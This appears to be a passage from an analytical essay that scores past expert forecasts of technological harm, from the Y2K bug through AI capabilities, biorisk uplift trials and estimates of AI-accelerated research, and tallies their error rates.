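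*Y2K Aftermath* (2000), the final report of the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, listed many smaller problems. About $50 million in payments from Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans, arrived a day late. In Delaware, 800 slot machines shut down. Seven nuclear power plants had minor faults outside their safety systems. Some shops charged customers' cards more than once because they had not installed a free upgrade to their payment software. British babies received birth certificates dated 1900, and an automated radio station in New Zealand kept replaying the 11 p.m. news from New Year's Eve because 99 is greater than 00.

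In late January 2000, managers of repair programmes compared their experiences at a conference in California. Stuart Umpleby (2001), in *Why the Century Date Change Occurred So Smoothly*, reports that they classed 80% of the failures as insignificant, 16% as brief interruptions to a service and 4% as significant interruptions.

The total number of failures is unknown, because companies and governments had no reason to publicise problems they could fix quietly. On an official international website, 32 countries reported no incidents, although reliable news services had found many there. Bennett told the Senate that people abroad were "simply embarrassed", according to Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug* (2000). A country could hide a broken payroll system but not a national blackout, and Hamre said that American satellite photographs of other countries during the date change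 showed the lights on.

### What the repairs cost

Estimates of the spending differ widely, partly because they cover different things:

| Where | Estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| World, private sector only | $200 billion | International Y2K Cooperation Center |
| World | $320 billion | IDC, a consultancy |
| World | $500 billion | A *Newsweek* journalist |
| United States | $100 billion | US Commerce Department |
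| United States | $134 billion | IDC |
| United States | $150–225 billion | Gartner, a consultancy |
| Britain | £20 billion | *Computer Weekly* |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | At least $15 billion | Lee Tablewski, University of Miami |

Many organisations spent some of this money on new computers that they would have needed within a few years anyway. Many also made their first full list of the systems they owned.

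In January 2000 IDC estimated that the world had overspent by some $70 billion on the year 2000 bug. Computerworld's *Did IS Spend Too Much on Y2K Bug Fix?* breaks this down into $40 to $50 billion on unnecessary repairs, about $20 billion on contingency plans and $6.5 billion on extra staff for the new year. John Gantz, who led the research, called the unnecessary spending a "hype tax".

The overspending comes to about 22% of IDC's total, which implies that about 78% of the money was well spent. Leon Kappelman, an information systems professor who had worked on several technical committees for the bug, later guessed 80% to 90%, according to Slate. Both figures are estimates, because calculating the waste would require knowing which of the repaired systems would have failed and how much each failure would have cost.

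### Countries and firms that did little

The sceptics' favourite example was Italy, a rich country with plenty of computers. Its official committee for the bug first met only in February 1999, and Quiggin says that Italians limited their repairs to critical systems, yet the country had no serious disruption. Russia spent far less than Britain and also had no visible disaster. Before the date change, Ross Anderson had noticed that British companies such as BT and Unilever were spending hundreds of millions of pounds on the bug, while counterparts with similar equipment in South Korea and the Czech Republic were doing nothing about it. He concluded that they "could not both be right".

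The United States had more than 23 million small firms. Surveys showed that many were not ready, but few reported any trouble in January 2000. Anderson also examined Cambridge University, whose 150 or so departments, colleges and institutes resemble a varied group of small and medium-sized businesses. He found no bug that would have seriously harmed the university's work, even if everyone had ignored it until January. For example, if an electronic door lock failed, staff could fit a metal one in half an hour. Anderson published this on 11 December 1999, before the outcome was known.

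Defenders of the repairs have three main replies, one of which is that the unprepared countries relied less on computers. Koskinen made this argument about developing countries, according to the National Communications System (2000), and it is convincing for the poorest of them. Quiggin calls it absurd when applied to Italy. He adds that the countries with the oldest computers should have had the most trouble, because old programs were the most likely to use two-digit years.

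The spending figures also weaken this reply. The International Y2K Cooperation Center compared spending in 50 countries, adjusting for the number of automated systems in each, and its index still ranged from $318 in Sweden to $2 in Bulgaria. After this adjustment, differences in the number of computers cannot explain most of the gap.

Another reply is that countries started late but worked fast. By 1999 repair tools were cheap and accurate, and early starters had published lists of the equipment that needed attention. Only six to eight manufacturers made the control systems that caused the most concern in power grids, pipelines and waterworks, so late starters knew where to look. Some countries set their computers' clocks back to 1972, a year with the same calendar as 2000. Russian and Ukrainian engineers ran some power plants by hand. These precautions cost far less than a full repair.

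The strongest reply is that the unprepared received repairs made elsewhere. When the Italian government's coordinator asked the main utilities about their progress, they answered, "It's been fixed". According to Umpleby, multinational companies had been working with the utilities without telling the government. Motorola helped its Asian suppliers find faults and paid for extra support to keep paging and radio networks running in Italy. Software makers also distributed corrections worldwide, and according to The Conversation, these protected South Korea, Russia and small businesses. Even Cambridge University depended on such help, because some of its most expensive equipment, including scanners, would have failed without the manufacturers' corrections.

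The comparison with Italy is also weaker than it first appeared. Critics said the Italian government had spent only £1.6 million on the bug, but that figure was the running cost of its coordination office. *Was Y2K a costly non-event?* (Goodwin, 2000) cites Gartner's view that Italian businesses and government departments spent billions. Neither Anderson nor The Conversation gives spending figures for South Korea.

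Quiggin answers that if relying on other people's repairs worked so well, Australia should have done the same. This is a fair criticism of the later and less important spending, but somebody had to write the corrections first, so not every country could have waited. The control group therefore shows that countries could get through the date change with much less work than the United States or Britain did, but not what would have happened if nobody had repaired anything.

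### Why officials overestimated foreign risk

On 4 January 2000, Hamre explained the Pentagon's mistake. Some countries had shut systems down during the date change or used temporary fixes such as turning back clocks. American analysts had also overestimated how much other countries depended on computer-controlled infrastructure, and underestimated how accustomed people there were to doing things by hand. "If we had a failing", he said, it may have been to assume that the rest of the world worked like the United States. He still considered the forecasts honest, because officials had expressed the same fears to one another in private.

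The Senate committee blamed poor information. It found that Americans knew little about how automated foreign power and telephone systems were, and were unaware of many repairs made in the last two months of 1999. The International Y2K Cooperation Center noticed that outsiders often dismissed national coordinators' reassurances as self-serving. With rare exceptions, such as Paraguay's coordinator, the coordinators' forecasts proved more accurate. For example, Finland's gas company, which depended entirely on Russian gas, correctly rejected warnings that the supply would fail.

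Better information reached the US government before the date change. In the autumn of 1999, American embassies asked multinational companies about local utilities and found that the companies were not very worried. By November, according to Umpleby, the government expected very few significant disruptions and had decided against evacuating Americans or sending large amounts of emergency supplies abroad. The State Department still issued a travel advisory that month about Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Moldova.

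### Repairing faults as they appeared

Quiggin argues that most organisations should have used "fix on failure", which means repairing a fault only after it appears. Businesses deal with most other software bugs this way, and staff can often do a failed system's work by hand for a few days. Quiggin makes an exception for a few critical systems that have to run continuously, such as an aircraft's navigation computer.

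The case depends on failures being spread out, because programmers could not repair everything at once. Quiggin had good evidence on this point, because many organisations began their 2000 financial year during 1999 and their accounting systems coped. Gartner had forecast that 35% of failures would happen in 1999, which implied about twice as many in 2000. Since nobody had reported a critical failure in 1999, Quiggin concluded that the best estimate for 2000 was also zero.

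That conclusion is too strong. Repairs had already prevented some failures that would have appeared in 1999, and a quiet year for accounting software was weak evidence about embedded chips, whose failures Gartner expected to peak at the new year. Still, findings from the President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion, which Koskinen chaired, partly supported Quiggin's view. The council cited surveys showing that over 70% of companies had already had failures caused by the bug, almost all of them unnoticed by the public. It concluded from this that companies could fix most such problems without inconveniencing anyone.

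Large companies had a better case for repairing everything important in advance. A manager at Sainsbury's, a British supermarket chain, said that its tills and parts of its supply chain "would have stopped dead". He had an interest in defending the expense, but a supermarket cannot easily run without tills, and Quiggin's exception would probably cover them. The disagreement is about the many less important systems. Repairing most of those only after they failed would probably have been cheaper, though Quiggin does not calculate the saving.

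Quiggin blames the overspending mainly on incentives. Managers who recommended waiting would get little credit for the savings and could be sued if anything broke, while those who repaired everything ran almost no risk, because if nothing failed, the repairs would appear to have worked. These incentives may also explain why few people inside organisations challenged the gloomiest forecasts.

### Scoring the forecasts

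| Forecast | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Unrepaired software will make date errors | About right |
| 2–3% of embedded chips will fail | Overshot |
| Unprepared countries will suffer serious disruption | Overshot |
| There is a 70% chance of a severe world recession | Overshot |
| Repairs will cost over $4 per line by 1998 | Overshot |
| Major American networks will keep working (November 1999) | About right |
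| Without any repairs, the world economy would suffer serious harm | Cannot be scored (treated) |

The forecast that unrepaired programs would fail was right, as the repeated card charges showed. Most of the visible failures were minor, but they came from systems that their owners had missed or considered unimportant, so they do not show how a bank with unrepaired software would have fared.

The forecast for embedded chips was wrong by a much larger factor. By the last quarter of 1999, the Senate committee had test results that pointed to a failure rate of 0.001%, 2,000 to 3,000 times lower than the earlier projection. Repairs are unlikely to explain the difference, because the later figure comes from testing equipment rather than counting breakdowns in January 2000.

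Forecasters were wrong about the countries they considered unprepared, which had made more repairs than outsiders knew and could cope with failures better than expected. This conclusion applies to those countries as they were on 1 January 2000, after all the help they had received.

The US economy grew by about 4% in 2000. The recession that began in March 2001 followed a collapse in technology shares and had little to do with dates in software. The repairs do not excuse Yardeni's forecast, because he had allowed for them by expecting most systems to be ready but some important ones to fail. However, he put the odds of a recession at 70%, so one failed forecast is weak evidence about his judgement. It is even weaker evidence about economists in general, since most of them had expected no recession.

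Nobody can determine how much of the work was necessary, because corrections reached even the countries that did little. Governments also made little effort to find out afterward. Australia's only official report on its A$12 billion effort was 17 pages long and did not compare costs with benefits. Twenty-five years later, Quiggin observed in *Y2K* that hardly anyone on either side of the argument over the spending had changed their mind.

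## Forecasts of dangerous AI capabilities since 2019

Programmers knew the date on which the year 2000 bug would take effect, but people who forecast the dangers of AI have to guess when a model will gain an ability and what anyone will then do with it. Forecasts of capability are easier to score than forecasts of harm, because a test can show whether a model writes convincing news or answers virology questions. Harm also depends on whether somebody tries to misuse the model and whether anything stops them. Uplift, which is how much a model improves a person's ability to do a harmful task compared with other tools, falls between capability and harm.

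A popular hypothesis is that AI capabilities arrive sooner than experts forecast, while harms arrive later. Grey and Segerie (2025) make the first claim in their textbook chapter *The AI Risk Spectrum*, writing that capabilities "often emerge faster than experts expect". Most of the forecasts that can be scored so far fit the hypothesis, but there are few of them.

### The staged release of GPT-2

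In February 2019 the AI company OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue any text a user typed. The company published only a small version and held back the largest, which had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). It feared people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others online and mass-produce spam and abuse. It released bigger versions in May and August, and the full model in November, when it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

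OpenAI was right about the capability. In surveys by Cornell University researchers, readers gave the full model's news stories an average credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the August version, so withholding the full model made little difference. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute also showed that extremists could retrain the model to write propaganda for their cause.

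Fears of harm were excessive, at least for GPT-2. OpenAI's delay in releasing the full model cannot explain the lack of misuse, because two graduate students at Brown University published a copy of similar size in August 2019, and anyone could download the original from November. In May 2024 OpenAI reported that it had shut down five covert influence campaigns that used its much stronger later models, and that none seemed to have gained a meaningfully larger audience by using them. OpenAI had given no probability of harm from GPT-2 and had called the staged release an experiment in how to publish such work, though critics often cite the model when they accuse AI researchers of crying wolf.

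### Deepfakes in the 2024 elections

A deepfake is a video, image or audio recording made with AI in which a person appears to say or do something they did not. In January 2024, with elections due in more than 60 countries, the World Economic Forum published a survey in which nearly 1,500 experts ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk of the next two years. The Forum cited AI-made fakes and the coming elections. Later that month, thousands of voters in New Hampshire received a call in which a copy of President Joe Biden's voice told them not to vote in the state's primary, which Biden won easily.

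Several groups later counted the fakes:

- Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton University, examined 78 election deepfakes that the magazine *Wired* had collected. Half involved no intent to deceive. For the deceptive ones, they judged that somebody could have made similar content cheaply without AI.
- The Alan Turing Institute in London found 16 viral cases of AI disinformation in the British general election and 11 in the European and French elections together. It found no evidence that they had measurably changed a result.
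- Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, said that around major elections, AI content about elections, politics and social topics made up less than 1% of all the misinformation that its fact-checkers had rated.

All three counts cover only fakes that somebody noticed, so they leave out convincing ones and most of those in private messages. Meta also had an interest in reporting a low figure. The warnings did prompt some precautions. Twenty technology companies signed an agreement against deceptive election content in February 2024, and US regulators banned AI voices in unsolicited automated calls. But free tools for cloning voices and faces remained easy to find, so the precautions probably explain only a small part of why there was so little disruption. The warnings of serious disruption to the 2024 elections therefore count as an overshoot.

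Judging deepfakes only by the elections, where they did little harm, would miss the serious harm they did elsewhere. In 2019 the security company Deeptrace found that 96% of nearly 15,000 deepfake videos online were pornography, made without the consent of the people shown. In early 2024 criminals used fake colleagues on a video call to persuade an employee of the engineering company Arup in Hong Kong to transfer about $25 million.

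### The MATH benchmark

In 2021 Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published MATH, a benchmark for comparing AI models on a fixed set of 12,500 problems from American school mathematics competitions. The best model solved 6.9% of them. A computer science student who disliked mathematics solved about 40%, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad solved 90%.

In 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, paid professional forecasters to predict the best AI score on MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics problems, in each of the next four years. They expected 12.7% by the end of June 2022 and about 52% by June 2025. Steinhardt had expected slower progress and wrote that the 2025 figure was a big surprise. In the last days of June 2022, Google announced a model called Minerva that scored 50.3%, about four times the forecast for that year and close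 to the forecast for 2025. By June 2025 the best models solved more than 90% of the problems.

A single new result can change a forecast about the world's best model from too high to too low. A week before Google's announcement, the best published score was still 6.9%, and the forecasters would have looked too optimistic. Progress was not faster than they expected on every benchmark. Models beat the forecasts on a broad test of knowledge but fell slightly short on a measure of reliability, which tested whether they could recognise images altered to fool them.

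### What biologists expected from language models

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong records in forecasting contests about the danger from large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots. Among the experts, 78% had a doctorate, and 59% reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology.

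The participants estimated the probability that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, by accident or on purpose. They then estimated it again under 13 assumptions about what AI could do, and under further assumptions about safeguards. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, a summary by the group that ran the survey, gives these median answers from the experts:

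| Assumption | Chance of an epidemic in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best of five teams of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, but AI companies protect their models against jailbreaks and the law requires DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders | 0.4% |

A jailbreak is a trick that gets a model to ignore its safety rules. The generalists gave similar answers about how AI capabilities would change the risk.

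Most participants did not expect AI to match the best virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a test of troubleshooting, until after 2030. In April 2025, a few months after the survey, the researchers worked with SecureBio, a biosecurity group, and found that OpenAI's o3 already matched them. AI could probably also give strong answers to long questions about creating biological threats, another of the capabilities in the survey. The capability forecasts were therefore at least five years too late.

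The forecasts of harm cannot be scored, because 2028 has not come and a year without such an epidemic would be almost as likely at an annual risk of 1.5% as at 0.3%. Even over ten years, the chance of no such epidemic is 86% at the higher rate and 97% at the lower one. Safeguards also make scoring harder, because they could prevent the forecast harm. Anthropic, for example, released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with extra protections as a precaution.

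If we take the experts' answers literally, the two results together imply that the risk has already risen fivefold. But someone who learns that a model passed the test five years early could reasonably decide that the test was a poorer sign of danger than they had thought. A later survey by the same institute, which began after o3's result, suggests that forecasters did something like this, since its participants again gave a median of 0.3% for a large outbreak in 2028. The two groups and the exact questions differed, so the comparison is only suggestive.

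### A laboratory trial with novices

The troubleshooting test measures what a model knows, but someone trying to make a virus also needs to handle cells and equipment. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether LLMs help beginners with this laboratory work. The nonprofit Active Site ran the trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had almost no laboratory experience.

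The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including o3. They switched off the filters that block dangerous biology questions. Participants worked alone in 39 four-hour sessions. Participants received goals, such as keeping human cells alive through several generations, but no instructions, and had to choose the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

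The main outcome was whether a person completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus. Five people in the internet group (6.6%) and four in the AI group (5.2%) did so. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, which excludes a tripling of the success rate but not a doubling.

Other results were more favourable to AI. In the AI group 69% succeeded at growing cells, against 55% in the internet group, though this difference could have been chance. The AI group also took about six days less. A larger share of the AI group reached each of the intermediate steps the researchers tracked, except for one of the 22. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to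 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and materials, and beginners could not easily spot the errors. People who used AI more did no better at growing cells, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph to a model. Both groups rated YouTube more useful than any single model, perhaps because a video shows how to hold the equipment.

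The trial may understate what AI can do for a determined attacker, who could practise for longer than eight weeks and would learn to use the models better. But it was also easier than a real attempt in some ways, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified the DNA work and let people attempt the tasks separately instead of carrying one project through to the end. The models it tested are now more than a year old, so the result is useful for checking forecasts about 2025 but much less useful for judging the models of late 2026.

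### How well forecasters predicted the trial

Before the results were known to them, 77 people had predicted the share of each group that would finish the core tasks. They were 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virology experts and 30 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate forecasts. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, report the medians for the virologists, the superforecasters and all 77 people. The researchers who planned the trial had made their own assumptions:

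| Forecast | Internet only | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology experts | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| All 77 people | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| The trial's planners | 18.8% | 40.4% | 2.1 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the virologists and the superforecasters.

The forecast for the AI group was too high by a factor of five. If the true rate had been 27%, about 21 of the 77 people should have finished, and the chance of four or fewer finishing would have been about one in a million. Even at the superforecasters' 16%, that chance would have been only about one in 280. The overall forecast of 12% for the internet group was less clearly wrong, since five or fewer successes would occur about 9% of the time at that rate.

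Parry and colleagues conclude that the superforecasters did best and the virologists worst, but they call the differences noisy because the groups were so small. The order is less clear for uplift. The virologists expected far too many people to succeed, with or without AI, but they expected AI to multiply the success rate by only 1.3, close to the pooled estimate of 1.4. The forecasters clearly overestimated how many beginners would succeed with AI. However, all the ratios in the table are inside the trial's 95% interval, so the trial was too small to show whether they also overestimated the uplift.

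Experts probably misjudged the work because they had forgotten what it is like to start without a teacher. But they also overestimated the difficulty of at least one task. Hong and colleagues had assumed that beginners would struggle to grow cells, which people traditionally learn from a mentor, yet more than half of the internet group managed it.

After seeing the results, 65 of the forecasters answered again. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The forecasters also predicted the results of repeating the trial with newer models. Their median forecast for the AI group's success rate was 7% in 2026 and 11% in 2030. If a repeat showed 25% succeeding with AI and 5% without it, they would put the outbreak risk at 0.7%.

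### The speed of research at Anthropic

AI can also speed up AI research, which would make every other dangerous capability arrive sooner. Anthropic covered this possibility in a risk report published in August 2026. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), the company said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was going twice as fast. Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling as a warning threshold. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company crosses the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the best earlier rate, and automated research is a plausible cause.

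METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, read a private version of the report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the private and public versions differed. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor". METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

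METR (2026) had criticized a similar gap in its review of Anthropic's February report. It wrote that the company's argument missed the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do the research alone. METR accepted the conclusion that the risk was very low, but mostly because of evidence from outside the report.

METR also published its own estimate on the same day as the November review. Most of the team thought that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. They attributed roughly 80% of the increase to AI. Benchmark scores alone gave a speed-up of 1.9 times, but other reasonable assumptions about task difficulty gave speed-ups from 1.1 to 2.9 times. Outsiders cannot check much of this because,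 according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative.

Anthropic's statement in August was an estimate of the present, so it is weak evidence about forecasting. It may also have been literally true, since 1.97 is less than two. A forecast by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt is a better test. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that he had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. If METR's central estimate is right, the extra speed was at least three times what Greenblatt expected. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks the result points to faster progress than most outside researchers had projected, including the team behind "AI 2027", a scenario of unusually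 rapid progress. Mowshowitz was not surprised, and notes that six weeks earlier Anthropic had itself reported a speed-up of at least 1.5 times.

### Do experts expect abilities too late and harms too soon?

For capability and uplift, "undershot" here means that AI did better, or improved sooner, than experts expected.

| Forecast | Type | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 2019: GPT-2 can write convincing false news | Capability | About right |
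| 2019: people will misuse GPT-2 on a large scale | Harm | Overshot |
| 2021: AI will solve 12.7% of MATH by mid-2022 | Capability | Undershot |
| 2024: fakes will seriously disrupt that year's elections | Harm | Overshot |
| 2025: AI will match the best virologists on a test after 2030 | Capability | Undershot |
| 2025: 27% of beginners with AI will finish the core laboratory tasks | Uplift | Overshot |
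| 2025: certain AI abilities raise the yearly risk of an epidemic to 1.5% | Harm | Cannot be scored |
| 2026: AI will speed up AI research by 1.15 to 1.3 times | Capability | Probably undershot |

Three of the four capability forecasts were too low, and both of the harm forecasts that can be scored were too high. The laboratory trial suggests how both errors can occur at once. OpenAI's o3 matched the best virologists on a written test years earlier than forecast, yet beginners who could use o3 and other leading models did no better at the core laboratory tasks than beginners who could not. Experts who treat a high test score as equivalent to practical help will expect the score too late and overestimate its effects.

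Differences in how capabilities and harms come about also give reason to expect this pattern. A capability forecast comes true as soon as any one of many companies succeeds, so its timing depends on the fastest company. A harm usually requires a chain of events, and a failure at any step prevents it, as with the feared epidemics from gene splicing. Forecasters who underestimate these effects will predict capabilities too late and overestimate the chance of harm, even if they are neither complacent nor alarmist by temperament.

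The table is weak evidence because its forecasts are well known partly for having been wrong. Adding others would weaken the pattern. In April 2019, for example, Elon Musk predicted that Tesla would have more than a million driverless taxis on the road in 2020, but the company only started a small service in 2025. Musk was selling cars, so he was hardly a neutral expert, but his forecast did overestimate a capability by years. The shortfall in recognising altered images also counts against the first half of the hypothesis.

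The second half is harder to test because "too soon" fits almost any outcome. The hypothesis appears correct whether a feared harm comes ten years late or never comes. A fair test needs forecasts that give a date and an amount. It also needs to cover harms that experts discussed less, because counting only the prominent warnings leaves out most missed alarms. Sexual deepfakes and fraud may be missed alarms, but showing that experts underestimated them would require dated forecasts of their scale.

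Repeating the laboratory trial could provide some of the clearest evidence. Forecasters now expect only 7% of beginners with 2026 models to finish the core tasks. If 25% did, experts would have gone from overestimating practical help to underestimating it within a year, and the gap between test scores and laboratory work would seem specific to the 2025 models. A single AI-assisted attack that killed thousands of people would do far more harm than either of the mistaken warnings in the table.

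## Error rates and patterns across the cases

Of the 37 forecasts with a clear verdict across the seven cases, 11 overshot, 12 undershot and 14 were about right. The AI forecasts alone are too few to show how experts usually go wrong. Another four forecasts across the cases have no verdict because precautions may have prevented the harm. The table lists all 41 by case and leaves out at least 13 others that were too vague, are not yet due, or depended on something that never happened.

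| Forecast | Year | Verdict | Treated |
|---|---|---|---|
| One core melt per 20,000 reactor-years | 1975 | About right | Yes |
| Few early deaths from a typical core melt | 1975 | About right | No |
| No allowance for deaths from evacuation | 1975 | Undershot | No |
| At most one large radioactive release per 100,000 reactor-years | After 1975 | Undershot | Yes |
| One Shuttle lost in 100,000 flights (managers) | 1986 | Undershot | No |
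| One Shuttle lost in 100 flights (engineers) | 1986 | About right | No |
| Bacteria with tumour virus DNA may spread cancer | 1974 | Overshot | No |
| Animal DNA in bacteria may release tumour viruses | 1974 | Overshot | No |
| *E. coli* K-12 may spread new DNA widely | 1974 | Overshot | No |
| New toxin or resistance genes may make bacteria more dangerous | 1974 | Cannot be scored | Yes |
| Gene therapy is very unlikely to cause leukaemia | About 1999 | Undershot | No |
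| CFCs will damage the ozone layer | 1974 | About right | Yes |
| CFCs will destroy 16.5% of ozone | 1979 | Cannot be scored | Yes |
| CFCs will destroy 2–4% of ozone | 1984 | Undershot | Yes |
| No Antarctic ozone hole in any model | Before 1985 | Undershot | No |
| Less advanced countries cannot develop uranium enrichment | 1977 | Undershot | No |
| Argentina will probably not build a bomb | 1977 | About right | No |
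| Small field tests are unlikely to do widespread damage | 1988 | About right | No |
| No natural disaster should cause long, widespread blackouts | 1990 | Undershot | No |
| Few if any weapon-seeking states will have reliable long-range delivery | 1993 | Undershot | No |
| Former Soviet republics might keep nuclear weapons | 1993 | Cannot be scored | Yes |
| Open computer systems cannot be made secure | 1970 | About right | No |
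| Repaired systems remain cheap to break into | 1972 | About right | No |
| Computer breaches will become more widespread | 1990 | About right | No |
| The internet will collapse from overload | 1995 | Overshot | No |
| Very large computer incidents will occur | 1996 | About right | No |
| No electronic disaster is around the corner | 1997 | About right | No |
| Unrepaired software will make date errors | From 1986 | About right | No |
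| Date repairs will cost over $4 per line | 1996 | Overshot | No |
| 70% chance of a severe world recession | 1998 | Overshot | Yes |
| 2–3% of embedded chips will fail | 1998–99 | Overshot | No |
| Unprepared countries will suffer serious disruption | 1999 | Overshot | Yes |
| Major American networks will keep working | 1999 | About right | No |
| Serious economic harm if nobody repairs anything | 1990s | Cannot be scored | Yes |
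| GPT-2 can write convincing false news | 2019 | About right | No |
| People will misuse GPT-2 on a large scale | 2019 | Overshot | No |
| AI will solve 12.7% of MATH by mid-2022 | 2021 | Undershot | No |
| Fakes will seriously disrupt the year's elections | 2024 | Overshot | No |
| AI will match the best virologists on a test after 2030 | 2025 | Undershot | No |
| 27% of beginners with AI will finish core laboratory tasks | 2025 | Overshot | No |
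| AI will speed up AI research by 1.15 to 1.3 times | 2026 | Probably undershot | No |

### Three ways to count treated forecasts

Ten of the forecasts are treated, meaning that people took precautions against the harm. Precautions can prevent a harm but not create one, so the verdicts stand for the four treated forecasts that were about right or too low. The other six are warnings of harm that did not appear. They could be counted as either true or false, because the precautions may have prevented the harm. The table below gives results with the six counted as true, with the six counted as false, and with all ten treated forecasts left out. The ranges are 95% intervals.

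The last column counts only plain warnings, meaning statements that a harm was coming or was a serious possibility. It excludes reassurances, low estimates, and forecasts about AI abilities or repair costs.

| Rule | Overshot | Undershot | False alarms among plain warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts as they stand | 11 of 37: 30% (17–46%) | 12 of 37: 32% (20–49%) | 9 of 16: 56% (33–77%) |
| The six count as true | 9 of 41: 22% (12–37%) | 12 of 41: 29% (18–44%) | 7 of 20: 35% (18–57%) |
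| The six count as false | 15 of 41: 37% (24–52%) | 12 of 41: 29% (18–44%) | 13 of 20: 65% (43–82%) |
| Treated forecasts left out | 9 of 31: 29% (16–47%) | 10 of 31: 32% (19–50%) | 7 of 13: 54% (29–77%) |

Under every rule, more than a fifth of the experts' forecasts were too high and more than a quarter were too low. The table cannot show which error is more common, because the answer changes with the rule, or whether most plain warnings were false. But enough of these warnings were false, and enough were true, that people should check one before accepting or dismissing it.

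The true uncertainty is larger than the intervals show, because they were calculated as if the forecasts were independent, but the three overshot warnings about gene splicing came from one letter. Deciding which cases count as treated also takes judgement. Someone who thinks laboratory containment prevented harm in those three cases could count them as true, and the lowest overshoot figure would fall from 22% to 15%. The results also depend on the mix of statements, since a collection with more official reassurances would make experts look more complacent.

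### Four patterns and their exceptions

Experts were better at predicting harm when they already knew how it would happen. Programmers had seen software mishandle dates, and hired attackers had broken into computers. By contrast, almost no experiments supported the fears about gene splicing, and the ozone hole depended on cloud reactions missing from the models. But gene therapy researchers knew how their virus could cause leukaemia and still thought it very unlikely, and analysts who understood date errors overestimated the damage abroad. Knowing the mechanism seems to help more in predicting whether a harm can happen than in predicting how much of it there will be.

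The two largest numerical errors were both in estimates of how often failures happen. NASA managers put the risk of losing a Shuttle about 1,500 times too low, and forecasters put the failure rate of embedded chips 2,000 to 3,000 times too high. Actual failure data supported a much better estimate in both cases, from the record of earlier rockets for the Shuttle and from tests of equipment for the chips.

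Experts usually predicted the frequency of failures better than their severity, though these two errors are also exceptions to that pattern. Core melts have been about three times as frequent as the 1975 study's central estimate, within its stated bounds, but the worst releases of radioactivity were more common than later studies implied. Computer break-ins spread as forecast, but the kind of disaster suggested by the comparison with Pearl Harbor has not happened. Date errors and election fakes both appeared but did less damage than people feared.

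Warnings from a technology's own builders have a mixed record. NASA's engineers were about right. Metcalfe, who helped invent Ethernet, wrongly predicted the internet's collapse, and OpenAI overestimated the misuse of GPT-2. Paul Berg said in 2007 that he and his colleagues had "overestimated the risks" of recombinant DNA, though he still thought caution had been sensible given the lack of data. Outsiders did no better or worse overall. Molina and Rowland, who did not work for the CFC industry, were right about ozone, and Yardeni was wrong about the recession.

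AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world* describes an older case. During the Second World War, physicists building the atomic bomb asked whether it might ignite the atmosphere. By one account, their leader Arthur Compton accepted a risk of slightly under three in a million, while Hans Bethe, another senior physicist, later said that ignition was "simply impossible". They could settle the question by calculation because they understood the physics. Biologists in 1974 could not settle theirs this way, and AI researchers today have no agreed method for calculating the risk of extinction.

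Forecasts of accidents were easier to score than forecasts of deliberate attacks. Evidence about accidents accumulates as reactors and rockets operate, but a terrorist attack may never be tried. Six of the 13 unscored forecasts missing from the long table concern attacks, including attacks on substations and the anthrax scenario. Some forecasts of deliberate harm could be scored, and they show that experts predicted routine crime well but overestimated both GPT-2 misuse and election fakes.

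### "Everything from trains to electricity"

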